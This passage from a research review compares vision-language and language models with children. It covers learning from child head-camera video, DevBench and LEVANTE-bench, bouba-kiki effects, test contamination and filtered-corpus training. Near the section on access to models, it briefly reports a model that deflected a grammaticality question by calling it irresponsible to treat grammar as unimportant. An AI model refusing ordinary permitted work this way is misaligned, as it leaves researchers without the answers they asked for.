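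Borrowed pretraining can enter in less obvious ways. Both Frank and colleagues and Vong and Lake used transcripts from speech-recognition software trained on a huge amount of audio. This probably matters little to their conclusions about text-based models. On the same videos of Sam, the model trained on automatic transcripts scored about five points lower than the one trained on human transcripts, so the software gave no advantage over a human transcriber. Having text at all is a larger advantage, and human transcripts provide it too. Using Gemini to sort the utterances relies more heavily on borrowed pretraining. The model that scored 88.8 per cent depended on internet-scale training both for its vision and for selecting the utterances worth learning from.

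The training data itself can be borrowed. Wang, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM*, argue that Sam's recordings cover too little of an infant's life and should be supplemented. They took captioned images from the web and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the captions as simple sentences that a parent might say to a two-year-old. GPT-4o also discarded images unlike an infant's daily experience, and CLIP helped select those that most resembled the head-camera frames. For comparison, the researchers added the same number of ordinary web images and captions instead. They tested a contrastive model of Vong and colleagues' design:

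| Training data | Objects in Sam's frames (%) | Two-word phrases (%) | Matching two phrases with two images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-camera data only | 60.9 | 64.9 | 9.3 |
| With rewritten web data | 58.1 | 70.2 | 20.3 |
| With ordinary web data | 60.2 | 68.4 | 10.7 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 16.7 |

The rewritten data helped most with phrases, such as telling "wash cup" from "fill cup", but ordinary web data produced about two thirds of that gain. The rewritten data didn't help the model name objects in Sam's frames. The improvement in the last column is the largest, but the final score is only a few points above chance. GPT-4o also wrote the phrases for the two-word test, so training on its sentences may have given the model an advantage on that test.

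Wang and colleagues' goal of training small models efficiently is reasonable, and they are right that an infant's life is more varied than the recordings. But their synthetic sentences are a poor substitute for what a child hears. GPT-4o could write them only because of its enormous training, and it wrote each one to fit a picture, whereas only about a tenth of the utterances in BabyView refer to anything in view. Success with such data would be weak evidence that real children's input is sufficient.

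Lin and colleagues have set up a public challenge in which entrants must train their models only on the 863 hours of BabyView. Entrants may not use other images, video, text or audio in training, even to initialize an encoder.

### The vision a child brings to word learning

Children already have a trained visual system when they start learning words. Infants first show signs of understanding words at about six to nine months, after some 2,000 to 3,000 waking hours of looking. On this view, an already trained encoder is a reasonable stand-in for the vision of an infant who is ready to learn words, and is more realistic than an encoder that starts from random numbers.

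Using DINOv3 strengthens this reply because the encoder learns from images without captions, so it can't supply word meanings as an encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP's, could. But DINOv3's training was still very unlike an infant's. It was equivalent to nearly 120 years of seeing at one frame a second, and it used photographs that people took and Meta curated. Photographers tend to put an object in the middle and in focus, which may teach an encoder what people regard as a separate thing, even without captions.

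Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn their visual representations or partly inherit them through evolution. Either way, it is fair to use the internet-trained encoder to study how words become attached to things a child can already recognise, but this can't show that a child's experience is enough to produce the ability to recognise them.

### Visual models that learn efficiently from children's video

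The case for learned vision would be much stronger if a network could develop good vision from children's video alone. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) have made substantial progress towards this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their network receives one complete video frame and a random 10 per cent of the patches from a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Because the visible patches are too few to show what the objects look like, the network has to take their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out how things have moved.

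Once the network is trained, the researchers extract information from it by making small changes to its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they move one patch of the cup and see which other parts of the predicted frame move with it, since those parts belong to the same object. To judge depth, they compare views of a scene from two slightly different positions, like those of a person's eyes. The network does these tasks "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples or further training.

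Aw and colleagues trained the network on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking experience. It correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90 per cent of the time. It found objects about as well as several systems trained on human-labelled images, although the best of those systems did better. On a new test of simple physics, such as what happens when a hand pushes one object into another, it was close to perfect in most categories.

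A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks. Versions that went through that child's video once, in order of age and with shuffling only within periods of up to a day, also did about as well. These results show that the objection about repeated passes doesn't hold for these visual abilities, and that ordinary video from a child's camera contains enough information to learn a good deal about motion, depth and objects.

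The learner's design also mattered, as networks trained with patches hidden equally in both frames did much worse. Aw and colleagues suggest that children might inherit a small scaffold (the learner's design, its learning method and the procedures for extracting information) and learn the content from experience. This proposal challenges nativists who think that infants need extensive built-in knowledge of objects, but it still builds in quite a lot. The researchers wrote a separate procedure for each task, and a child would have to inherit or learn something equivalent.

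The network also doesn't yet solve the problem that Frank and colleagues found. Aw and colleagues say it doesn't address how children learn named categories, which a word learner needs to call both a mug and a teacup "cup". Much of the network's advantage came from the special procedures. When the researchers compared visual features with a standard method instead, it performed about as well as other encoders that learn without labels. Frank and colleagues' word learner relies on features in much the same way, so replacing its encoder alone might not help much. A more promising experiment would use the network's object outlines to decide which part of a scene to match with a word, then test the result on the same 60 nouns.

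## Comparing web-trained vision-language models with children and adults

Some researchers give already trained models the tests that psychologists give to people. Most vision-language models in these comparisons learned from millions or billions of images, largely from the web, so the results can show how closely internet-scale models behave like people, but not what can be learned from a child's experience. More accurate models tend to match people better, but some of that match may only reflect their accuracy, and some may come from training text in which people describe or reveal how they respond.

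### Turning a picture test into a comparison

In a picture-vocabulary test, a child hears a word such as "swordfish" and chooses among four pictures. A model such as CLIP can take the same test. Researchers use the formula from contrastive training to convert the model's similarity scores for the four pictures into P, the probability of choosing each one. A constant, β, replaces 1 ÷ τ in the formula and determines how strongly the model favours the best match. At β = 0, the model chooses at random.

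Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DEVBENCH*, compared these probabilities with the share of people, h, who chose each picture. They used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ h × ln(h ÷ P)

The divergence is 0 if the model chooses each picture as often as people do, and it grows as their choices differ more. For each model, the researchers used the β that gave the lowest average divergence, so a model didn't score worse merely for being too confident or too cautious overall.

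This measure shows differences that accuracy does not. Suppose 80 per cent of five-year-olds choose the swordfish, 16 per cent choose another fish, and 2 per cent choose each of two unrelated objects. A model with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. Another model might give 16 per cent to one of the unrelated objects and 2 per cent to the other fish. It is just as accurate, but its divergence is 0.29. Unlike this model's mistakes, the children's mistakes suggest that they know roughly what sort of thing a swordfish is.

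DevBench has seven tasks, with data from people aged four months to adulthood. In one, toddlers aged 18 to 30 months hear a word and look at one of two pictures. In another, 11- and 12-year-olds match sentences to pictures. For "The brown horse chases the white dog", one of the wrong pictures might show a brown dog chasing a white horse. Tan and colleagues randomly split the people into halves and compared the two halves to show how low a divergence one can reasonably expect.

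| Divergence (lower is more human-like) | Words, toddlers | Words, age 3 to adult | Sentences, ages 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| CLIP, large version | 0.013 | 0.179 | 0.692 |
| BLIP, trained on 14 million images | 0.010 | 0.193 | 0.576 |
| Vong and colleagues' model of Sam | 0.060 | 0.740 | 0.911 |
| Untrained network | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.908 |

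CLIP and BLIP were close to people on words but not on sentences, where even BLIP was nearer to the untrained network than to the children. The sentence test uses cartoons, whereas CLIP learned mostly from photographs, though children can interpret such drawings from about age two. The model trained on Sam's head-camera video did no better than the untrained network on the larger vocabulary test, which includes words that toddlers rarely hear.

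The other tasks are less informative. On word association, every model had a divergence of 0.495, including the untrained network, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. On a task that measured how infants group objects, the model of Sam was the most human-like of the trained models, with a similarity of 0.138, and Tan and colleagues suggest that its visual representations are closer to an infant's. But the untrained network scored 0.246, almost as high as the similarity between infants (0.251), which makes this interpretation doubtful.

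Across the models, similarity to people was most strongly related to accuracy, less strongly to the number of parameters, and least strongly to the number of training images. The amount of data may still matter, because the models also differed in design.

### Whether a model's training resembles development

Tan and colleagues also tested 32 copies of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, saved during training. On the vocabulary test, early copies were most similar to younger children and later copies to older children and adults. This pattern resembles child development, but it does not by itself show that the model developed as children do.

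However, the less accurate finished models also resembled younger children, even though none of these models is an earlier stage of another. A simpler explanation is that young children and weak models both spread their choices over several pictures, while older children and strong models concentrate on the right one. A better test would check whether a copy saved during training makes the same mistakes as equally accurate children.

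The order of the training data is another problem. Children hear different things at different ages, but developers usually shuffle a model's data. An early checkpoint of OpenCLIP has therefore been trained on a small random sample of the web rather than on the equivalent of a toddler's surroundings, and swordfish appear about as often in that sample as in the full dataset.

Researchers also have no agreed way to convert training steps into age. Tan and colleagues list 32 billion training images for OpenCLIP. At one frame a second for 4,000 waking hours a year, or 14.4 million images a year, that is about 2,200 years of seeing. A copy of the model saved 1 per cent of the way through training would already have had 320 million images, or 22 years' worth. Researchers could instead match each copy to the age group it most resembles, but then the agreement in timing would be a result of their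 matching and could not count as a finding.

Researchers could still test such a conversion by fitting it to one task and using it to predict progress on others. DevBench's results suggest this would be difficult. As OpenCLIP trained, it became more like people on words and sentences, but less like adults at picking the odd one out of three pictures. Its similarity to infants rose and fell, and its word associations hardly changed. Models trained on a child's recordings in their original order, such as those of Raviv and colleagues, avoid the shuffling, but researchers have so far tested them on far fewer abilities.

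### Twenty-two models and 1,547 children

DevBench's models are now several years old. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. They tested 19 open models, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Because these models write an answer instead of scoring each picture, the researchers asked every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted how often the model chose each option.

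The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind (what a character in a story believes or feels), matrix reasoning (completing a visual pattern) and mental rotation. In the last, the child decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of another and which is a mirror image. The test adapts to each child, so able children get harder questions and their raw scores aren't comparable with other children's. Tan and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

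P(correct) = exp(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The full version also allows for guessing.

Larger models were generally more accurate. They did relatively well on language and mathematics but badly on matrix reasoning, and every model was near chance on mental rotation. Companies have since released stronger models, so these weaknesses may be partly out of date. Specialised vision networks can solve mental rotation problems, so the weaknesses are not a limit on networks in general.

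Tan and colleagues compared models with children at three levels:

- **Tasks.** More capable models found the same tasks easy or hard as children did, but even the best agreed with the children less than two random groups of children agreed with each other.
- **Questions within a task.** The correlations were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, and models found three-dimensional ones easier.
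- **Mistakes.** In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models best matched the least able children, and larger models matched abler children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

The last result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, partly because of how the researchers calculated divergence. If a model never chooses an option, they treat the option's probability as about one in a trillion. When 10 per cent of children choose that option, it alone adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 10⁻¹²), or about 2.5, to the divergence. If the model also chooses it 10 per cent of the time, the option adds nothing. A model that is always right therefore looks most like the most able children, who seldom choose wrong options, even if it has nothing else in common with them.

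The wording of the question also affects scores. In preliminary tests, the smallest Qwen model scored from 28 to 57 per cent in mathematics and from 48 to 84 per cent in vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Tan and colleagues sensibly used one standard prompt for the main comparison, but which children a small model resembles may depend partly on the prompt chosen.

The comparison also can't show how the models' training data affects their similarity to children. The researchers knew of no prominent family of text-generating vision-language models whose developers had released copies saved during training, and they had no access to any such model trained on children's experience.

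### Round and spiky words

Most people who are shown a rounded shape and a spiky one call the rounded one "bouba" and the spiky one "kiki". Aleksandra Ćwiek and colleagues tested speakers of 25 languages. English speakers matched each word to the expected shape 88 per cent of the time, but Mandarin speakers were close to chance. Researchers have reported the effect even in infants who don't yet speak. Possible causes include the acoustics of the words, the movements of the mouth and the sounds that round and spiky objects make. A model trained only on captioned images gets no direct input from any of these.

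Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, reported strong evidence for the kiki-bouba effect in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They identified the direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates ten adjectives such as "spiky" from ten such as "plump". Invented words like "kitaki" tended towards the spiky end and words like "bodubo" towards the round end. With CLIP, this test compares text with text, so the model could succeed without connecting either the invented words or the adjectives to shapes.

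Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, used images of shapes to test whether CLIP, ViLT, BLIP2 and GPT-4o share the human tendency to match spiky-sounding words with jagged shapes and round-sounding words with curved ones. They used 17 pairs of shapes, one jagged and one curved, and 36 syllables ranging from round-sounding ones such as "loo" to spiky-sounding ones such as "kee". When the researchers considered only the best-fitting syllable for each shape, CLIP and GPT-4o showed the tendency. CLIP also showed it when choosing a two-syllable word, but its scores for all the possible syllables and words showed no significant effect. GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials with two-syllable words, almost equally often for jagged and curved shapes. ViLT and BLIP2 didn't show the tendency in any test.

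In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) examined two versions of CLIP more thoroughly than they had the year before. They used more invented words and ten prompts, and counted a success only when the model labelled both shapes in a pair correctly. The models succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with ordinary adjectives such as "spiky" and "round", but were mostly at chance with invented words.

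In a second experiment, the researchers put both shapes in one image and used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image contribute most to its match with a label. If CLIP shared the human preference, the spiky shape should have contributed more to the match with "kiki". Neither version of CLIP reliably got both words of a pair right more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. One version favoured the round shape even for ordinary adjectives, so the method provides little evidence about whether that version has the preference. The other version passed the check with adjectives but still failed with invented words, which is better evidence that it lacks the preference.

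### What a match would have shown

If CLIP had matched people, at least three things could have explained it. CLIP might have developed the association from how things look and how their names are spelled. It might have picked it up from existing vocabulary, since many languages use certain sounds for certain meanings more often than by chance, and models can detect such patterns from text alone. Or it might have learned about the experiment itself, because web pages show the famous shapes with their names.

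Iida and Funakura's 2024 study of Japanese models supports the second explanation for the 2023 result. They applied Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method and did not find the effect, although Japanese speakers had the strongest effect in the study of 25 languages. In Japanese, the supposedly spiky sound "p" occurs in words for round things, such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby"). The method may therefore measure patterns in a particular vocabulary rather than a general link between sounds and shapes.

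Verhoef and colleagues tentatively suggest, from the partial effects in CLIP and GPT-4o, that physical experience may not be needed to learn the preference. This is reasonable as a claim about what can be learned from human-made text and images. But the people who made them already had the preference, so a model could learn it from their work. Infants can't read, so they must acquire it some other way.

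CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, possibly including pictures of this experiment, and still did not show a consistent human-like preference. This makes it a poor model of people in this respect. We can't tell from this result what CLIP is missing. It received written words instead of sounds, and it may have split an invented word into pieces that don't suggest the same shape as the whole word.

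Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, removed the first of these differences by playing recordings to models that accept speech. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" to the round shape and "kiki" to the spiky one every time, more consistently than people do. The researchers also asked models to rate 536 less familiar invented words for roundness and pointedness. Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39, compared with a ceiling of 0.84 set by how well people agree with each other. When it was asked in English and shown no shapes, Gemini called the sound of "kiki" round every time.

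Tsai and colleagues suspect that Gemini recognised the famous words "bouba" and "kiki" instead of responding to their sound. People judge a sound's roundness largely by how its energy is divided between low and high frequencies, and no model's ratings followed this cue nearly as closely. The open models failed even with "bouba" and "kiki", and one of them always picked whichever shape came first.

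### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or findings in a model's training data. It is common in large collections of web text, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites experiments in which models memorised test material from their pretraining data and scored higher as a result.

Psychological tests are particularly likely to appear in training data because researchers publish them and reuse them for decades. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which covered 21 models and four questionnaires, reports that models could accurately recall items from well-known questionnaires, identify how they are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. A model's answers may therefore reflect text about the questionnaire in its training data.

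LEVANTE-bench's questions are also public, so a model could have memorised some of them. Tan and colleagues don't consider this critical, because their conclusions aren't mainly about absolute scores. That is only partly reassuring, since memorisation would also make different questions easy for a model than for children.

Contamination doesn't always affect the result. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people and models on published experiments, gave models the experimental materials and asked for the title of the source paper. Commercial models got the exact title in 3.26 per cent of cases and open models in 0.11 per cent, and recognising a study did not seem to affect how well a model matched people. But a model can know what people do in an experiment without being able to name the paper. Oh and colleagues ruled out memorised passages as the cause of large models' poor fit to reading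 times, though their method looked for exact runs of words and could miss slightly altered passages.

Contamination usually casts more doubt on a match between model and human behaviour than on a mismatch. A model that reproduces a human preference it has read about may only be repeating the text, but one that has read about the preference and still behaves differently has failed despite the help. A mismatch needs other checks, such as whether the human result is reliable. *CogGym* repeated 15 experiments with 521 people and found that the new averages explained 84 per cent of the variation in the original ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 62 per cent. Most of the difference between the model and people was therefore not due to noisy data.

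Researchers can reduce contamination by inventing new words, shapes or stories, but the human-written text used in training is still full of human judgements. People describe things as they see them and choose words that sound right to them, so a model can learn to respond like a person from ordinary prose that never mentions an experiment. The more text a model is trained on, the harder it is to tell whether it developed a preference for the same reasons as people or learned it from their writing. Child-scale training reduces the amount of such text, though a child's own input also comes from people who share these preferences.

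### Sensitivity to concreteness

In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) report a more human-like result. People generally find concrete words, which name things they can perceive, such as "apple", easier to understand than abstract words, such as "justice". The researchers compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 vision models that Meta built from them. They gave all four models only text, so any difference should have come from training, not from seeing pictures during the test.

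The vision models did better on all four measures:

- They answered more questions correctly (77.5 against 68.0 per cent for the smaller pair, and 85.5 against 78.8 for the larger), and their lead was greatest on the most concrete questions.
- Their internal representations of equally concrete words were more alike.
- Their attention was more narrowly focused on a few words when they processed concrete words, and the difference from abstract words was clearer than in the text-only models.
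- Their ratings of how concrete words are were slightly closer to people's.

Roy and colleagues attribute these differences to visual training. Their design rules out some other explanations, such as differences between model families, but the way Meta built the vision models makes visual training a very unlikely explanation.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta added layers that carry information from a vision encoder into an existing language model. Meta (2024) states that it trained these layers on images and text but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters", so that the model would keep its text abilities. According to a note in code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the added layers take effect only when the user provides an image. *Llama Herd Expands* concludes that Llama 3.2 responds to text identically to Llama 3.1. If so, visual training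 can't have changed the answers to text-only questions, and the differences must come from something else, such as the exact versions of the models or how the researchers ran them.

The scores suggest a problem of this kind. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, the smaller text-only model scored 35.3 per cent and the corresponding vision model scored 71.9. A model that merely lacked physical knowledge should score about 50 per cent by guessing, so the text-only model may often have failed to answer in the required format. PIQA supplied only about a twelfth of the questions but accounts for nearly a third of the smaller vision model's overall advantage. Its questions are about handling physical objects and are probably more concrete than most, so such failures could help explain why the advantage grew with concreteness.

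Roy and colleagues acknowledge that word frequency may also account for some of the results. The human ratings they used, which cover 40,000 English words, have been public since 2014, so all four models may have trained on them. To isolate the effect of vision, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without images, as Amariucai and Warstadt did on a much smaller scale.

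## Conditions for choosing a model to compare with people

Researchers have proposed conditions on a model's training data, its abilities and how much of it they can inspect. A model should be trained on no more language than a person encounters and still be good enough at language to take the test, but these two conditions are hard to meet together. How much each condition matters depends on whether the model serves as a proof of concept, a model of adult processing or a model of how children learn.

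### The amount and kind of data

For Warstadt and Bowman, a model should receive no more data than a child does. It may receive less, since success with less data is more convincing.

The limit on training data is higher when the comparison is with adults. Wingfield and Connell proposed in 2022 that an English speaker's experience ranges from about 200 million words, for a 20-year-old who rarely reads, to 2 billion, for an avid reader over 60. With the upper figure as the limit, the Pythia models would qualify at the point where they best predict reading times, after about 1.6 billion words, but no model trained on the web at today's scale would.

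Dupoux also wants the input to be as close as possible to what reaches an infant's senses, because small simplifications can change the learning problem. Programs that can find word boundaries in error-free transcripts of speech sounds fail when given recordings. It is also hard to guess which details matter. A word-finding program did slightly worse on recordings of speech to children than on speech to adults, because parents' pronunciation varies more when they talk to children. This happened even though parents also exaggerate the differences between some vowels when they talk to infants, which ought to make words easier to find.

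Warstadt and Bowman ask for less realism, because a proof of concept requires only that the input be no richer than a child's. They accept transcripts for now, although written text marks word boundaries, and they call training on child-directed speech alone "probably overkill" because children hear other speech too. Bazin and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed standard for a developmentally plausible corpus, which makes this condition harder to check than a word limit.

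### What researchers need to inspect

Researchers can check either condition only if they know what is in the corpus. A searchable corpus also lets them count examples of a construction, remove them, and look for copies of the test. Shah and Varma add that the order of the training data matters, because a model's apparent stages of development may simply reflect that order.

What access to a model researchers need depends on the comparison. Comparisons using minimal pairs or reading times require the model's probabilities, those using similarity judgements usually require its internal representations, and those with children of different ages require copies saved during training. Shah and Varma note that most studies look only at the finished model. When a company releases none of these, researchers have to question the model in words, and its reply may not be one of the options. Shah and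 Varma cite a case in which a model was asked which of two sentences was grammatical and answered that it would be irresponsible to treat grammar as unimportant.

Chatbots raise a further problem because companies tune them on people's ratings of their answers, so their behaviour may reflect what raters liked as well as what the models learned from the original text. Shah and Varma recommend comparing models tuned in different ways, and cite evidence that training models to follow instructions makes them match brain-imaging data more closely. They also suggest tuning models on a few psychological tasks, such as judging how typical an example is of its category, to improve their match with people on other tasks. This is reasonable for predicting people's behaviour, but it would undermine a claim about learning, since children don't learn from a record of other people's test answers.

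Training a network several times reduces the risk that a result is due to chance. A network starts from random numbers, and it may learn a rule from one start but not from another. Dupoux suggests training from several starting points to measure how reliable a result is.

Models of learning especially need to reach similar results from different samples of speech, because children do. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) cites recordings of six children between the ages of one and three. Each pair of children shared, on average, fewer than 20 of their first 100 words, yet their grammars were very similar. A model that learns a rule from one sample of speech but not from another lacks this consistency.

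### Competence and sound tests

A model must be able to take the test, or its failure may have nothing to do with the knowledge in question. Dupoux also requires tests to measure what they are supposed to, give reliable results, and be suitable for adults, children and computers. The procedure for the computer must not give away the answer.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues dispute Warstadt and Bowman's view that a model's successes tell us more than its failures. A success is informative only if the model couldn't have achieved it by simpler means. To test this, they trained two very simple models on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa, a small masked model. One used sequences of up to five words, and the other used sequences of up to five parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. At least one beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets of sentences in the Zorro grammar test and on about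 a third of the 67 sets in BLiMP.

In four of BLiMP's six subject–verb agreement sets, the verb is next to the noun it must agree with. In the other two, that noun is always the first one, so a model could follow the rule "agree with the first noun" without ever representing a clause.

Warstadt and Bowman's argument still holds against this criticism if the test is sound, but researchers have to show that it is. Comparing the model with simple baselines is an easy way to start. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also recommend using example sentences from linguistics papers, with ratings from many native speakers, because these sentences are more varied than ones generated from templates. On one such collection, the language models' judgements were not consistent with people's.

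### Which claims need which conditions

| Condition | Proof of concept | Adult processing | Learning as a child does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more data than a person | Necessary if the claim is about children's input | Helpful, with an adult's experience as the ceiling | Necessary |
| Same kind of data | Must be no richer than a child's | Helpful | Necessary |
| Known, searchable corpus | Necessary | Helpful, mainly for ruling out contamination | Necessary |
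| Enough competence for the test | Necessary before a failure counts | Necessary | Necessary, at the level of the age compared |
| Access to the model | Usually probabilities | Probabilities or internal representations | Copies saved during training as well |
| Several training runs | Helpful for a success, necessary for a failure | Helpful | Necessary |
| No tuning on human preferences | Necessary if the claim is about children's input | Helpful | Necessary |

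One sound success is enough to show that something can be learned, but a model may fail just by chance. A model of how children learn has to meet the most conditions. It should match children of the age it is compared with, both in what they can do and in the mistakes they make.

### Why the bouba-kiki researchers chose CLIP

Researchers often choose models for other reasons. Verhoef and colleagues chose models that differed in design and training method, to see whether these differences affected the models' preference for matching "kiki" with spiky shapes. They included GPT-4o because of its exceptional performance, although OpenAI had disclosed neither its design nor its training data.

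Kouwenhoven and colleagues then concentrated on CLIP because it had come closest to the human preference in the earlier study, other researchers had found that it matched human decisions better than other models, and many newer vision-language models are built on it. None of these reasons concerns how CLIP's 400 million captioned images compare with a person's experience.

The choice still suited their question of whether such models share the preference. Picking the most human-like candidate favored a positive result, which makes the negative result stronger. They also checked how well CLIP handled ordinary adjectives such as "spiky" before interpreting its failure with invented words. If CLIP had succeeded, they would have needed a model trained on less data to argue that people could acquire the preference in the same way.

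A limit on training data would have favoured ViLT, another model in the first study. ViLT trained on 4.1 million images with 9.85 million captions. At one frame a second, the images amount to less than four months of a child's waking life, and the captions to about three and a half years of utterances. ViLT's data was still richer in kind than a child's experience, because captions describe their images. ViLT never showed the preference, but this can't be attributed to its smaller amount of data, because it also differs from CLIP in design.

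### The conflict between competence and data

Warstadt and Bowman describe how language models become less competent at grammar when trained on less data. RoBERTa, a masked model from 2019, was trained on about 30 billion words. In six of BLiMP's 12 areas of grammar, it scored higher than people or within two percentage points of them. Models of the same type trained on 100 million words reached this level in at most two areas, and those trained on 10 million words in only one.

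Training on more realistic data, such as recorded speech instead of text, can also produce a model too weak for studying most questions about grammar. When Warstadt and Bowman wrote, the best model trained on recorded speech scored only 58 per cent on a spoken version of BLiMP, where guessing gives 50 per cent. RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words of text scored over 79 per cent on the written version.

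Model design can involve a similar trade-off. The masked models that Bazin and colleagues consider less suitable for studying children do better on grammar tests than next-word models. One masked model from the first BabyLM Challenge scored 80 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million.

A child-scale model's failure may show only that the model was weak, and an internet-scale model's success may show only that it was trained on a lot of text. Warstadt and Bowman would prefer to replace some of the text with the images and interaction that children get, but so far these have done little to improve child-scale models' grammar. Researchers have three other ways to address the problem.

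### Training one design on several amounts of text

The most direct way to measure the effect of training data is to train the same model design on different amounts of text, say 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion words. Suppose it scores 52, 60, 78 and 92 per cent on some construction. The last score shows that the design can learn the construction and that the test can detect it, so the failure at 10 million words isn't due to the design or the test alone. The first two scores show what the design learns from about as much language as a child receives. Comparing unrelated models, such as a small network and Llama, can't isolate the effect of data, because the models differ in other ways too.

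Researchers using this approach must decide what to hold constant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained networks with GPT-2's design on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They used a larger network above 1.3 billion tokens because a network's ideal size grows with the amount of training data. This is good engineering practice, but differences in results between the smallest and largest amounts of data may come partly from network size. Training both networks on the same intermediate amount would separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

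Even a perfect series of models leaves the main question unanswered if only the largest succeed. The series would show how much text this model design needs, but a more efficient design might need less.

### Removing chosen sentences

Researchers can also control which evidence a model receives. In filtered-corpus training, they remove every sentence that contains a particular construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that construction. Warstadt and Bowman's example is "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has three clauses nested inside the main one. A model that was never trained on such a sentence but still rates "lives" as more likely than "live" must have relied on other evidence. Millière argues that this kind of control allows experiments on models to constrain theories of how people acquire language.

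The filter has to be thorough. Yang and colleagues used a grammar-analysis program to find questions whose subject contained a relative clause, because such questions directly show how to form yes/no questions. For binding, they removed every sentence in which a word such as "herself" followed at least two nouns or pronouns. This removed only 0.067 per cent of their 100-million-word corpus, including some harmless sentences. They checked a sample of the remaining text by hand.

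Models usually perform well despite such gaps in their training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that filtering had little effect on the grammaticality judgements of either kind of network tested. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", and their models still learned the pattern from related phrases.

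An experiment by Oba and colleagues (2024) seems to contradict this. They added sentences containing invented words (*w*) to the training text, as either direct evidence ("*w* loves herself") or indirect evidence ("*w* helping the child loves herself"). The models learned which pronoun went with the word only from direct evidence. The two results may be compatible, because Oba and colleagues tested whether models learn a fact about one new word, while the filtering studies tested whether they extend patterns that the rest of the corpus supports in many ways.

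To find out what the indirect evidence is, researchers have turned to influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues that used influence functions on 15 of BLiMP's constructions. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own tests, however, the sentences that influence functions identified were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction. For now, influence functions are better for suggesting which sentences to remove than for replacing retraining.

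Filtering only partly resolves the conflict between using a competent model and using one trained on a human amount of data. It removes direct evidence from a large corpus but leaves far more indirect evidence than a child gets. A model trained on billions of filtered words can show that direct examples are unnecessary, but not that a child's indirect evidence is enough. To test the latter, researchers have to filter a child-scale corpus, as Yang and colleagues did, and accept a weaker model.

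### Using large models to suggest hypotheses

A third way is to use an internet-scale model only to decide what to test in people. Shah and Varma compare this with drug discovery, where researchers screen many candidates before running a trial. Researchers can give new materials to a model that has matched people on many tasks, and treat any surprising behaviour as a hypothesis about people. The amount of text the model was trained on then matters little, because the evidence comes from the people tested.

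Shah and Varma go further, arguing that a good match on many tasks justifies confidence in the model's predictions for the next one. This is riskier, since the model may have done well on the earlier tasks because its training text described them. In that case, its results are weak evidence of how it will do on a task that nobody has written about. Shah and Varma therefore recommend running several experiments on each phenomenon.

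### Whether a new word names a new object

A toddler who sees a dog and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "Look at the dax!" tends to assume that "dax" means the gadget, because the dog already has a name. Psychologists call this assumption mutual exclusivity. It emerges at about 17 months, strengthens as vocabulary grows, and is weaker in bilingual children, who are used to things having two names. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether a model can acquire mutual exclusivity from transcripts of speech to children.

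After a pilot study, Cacioli preregistered the main experiment's hypotheses, statistical tests and training plan before training its models. The models used GPT-2's architecture and learned from 4.07 million words of American child-directed speech. Cacioli trained networks of three sizes (2.9, 8.9 and 33.5 million parameters) for 5, 10 or 20 epochs, with five random starts for each combination. The resulting 45 models took 31 hours to train on one graphics card.

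A text-only model has no objects in view, so Cacioli turned the assumption into a prediction about words. The main test compares what the model expects at the end of two passages such as these:

- There is a ball and a cup. This is a …
- There is a ball and a cup. That is a ball. This is a …

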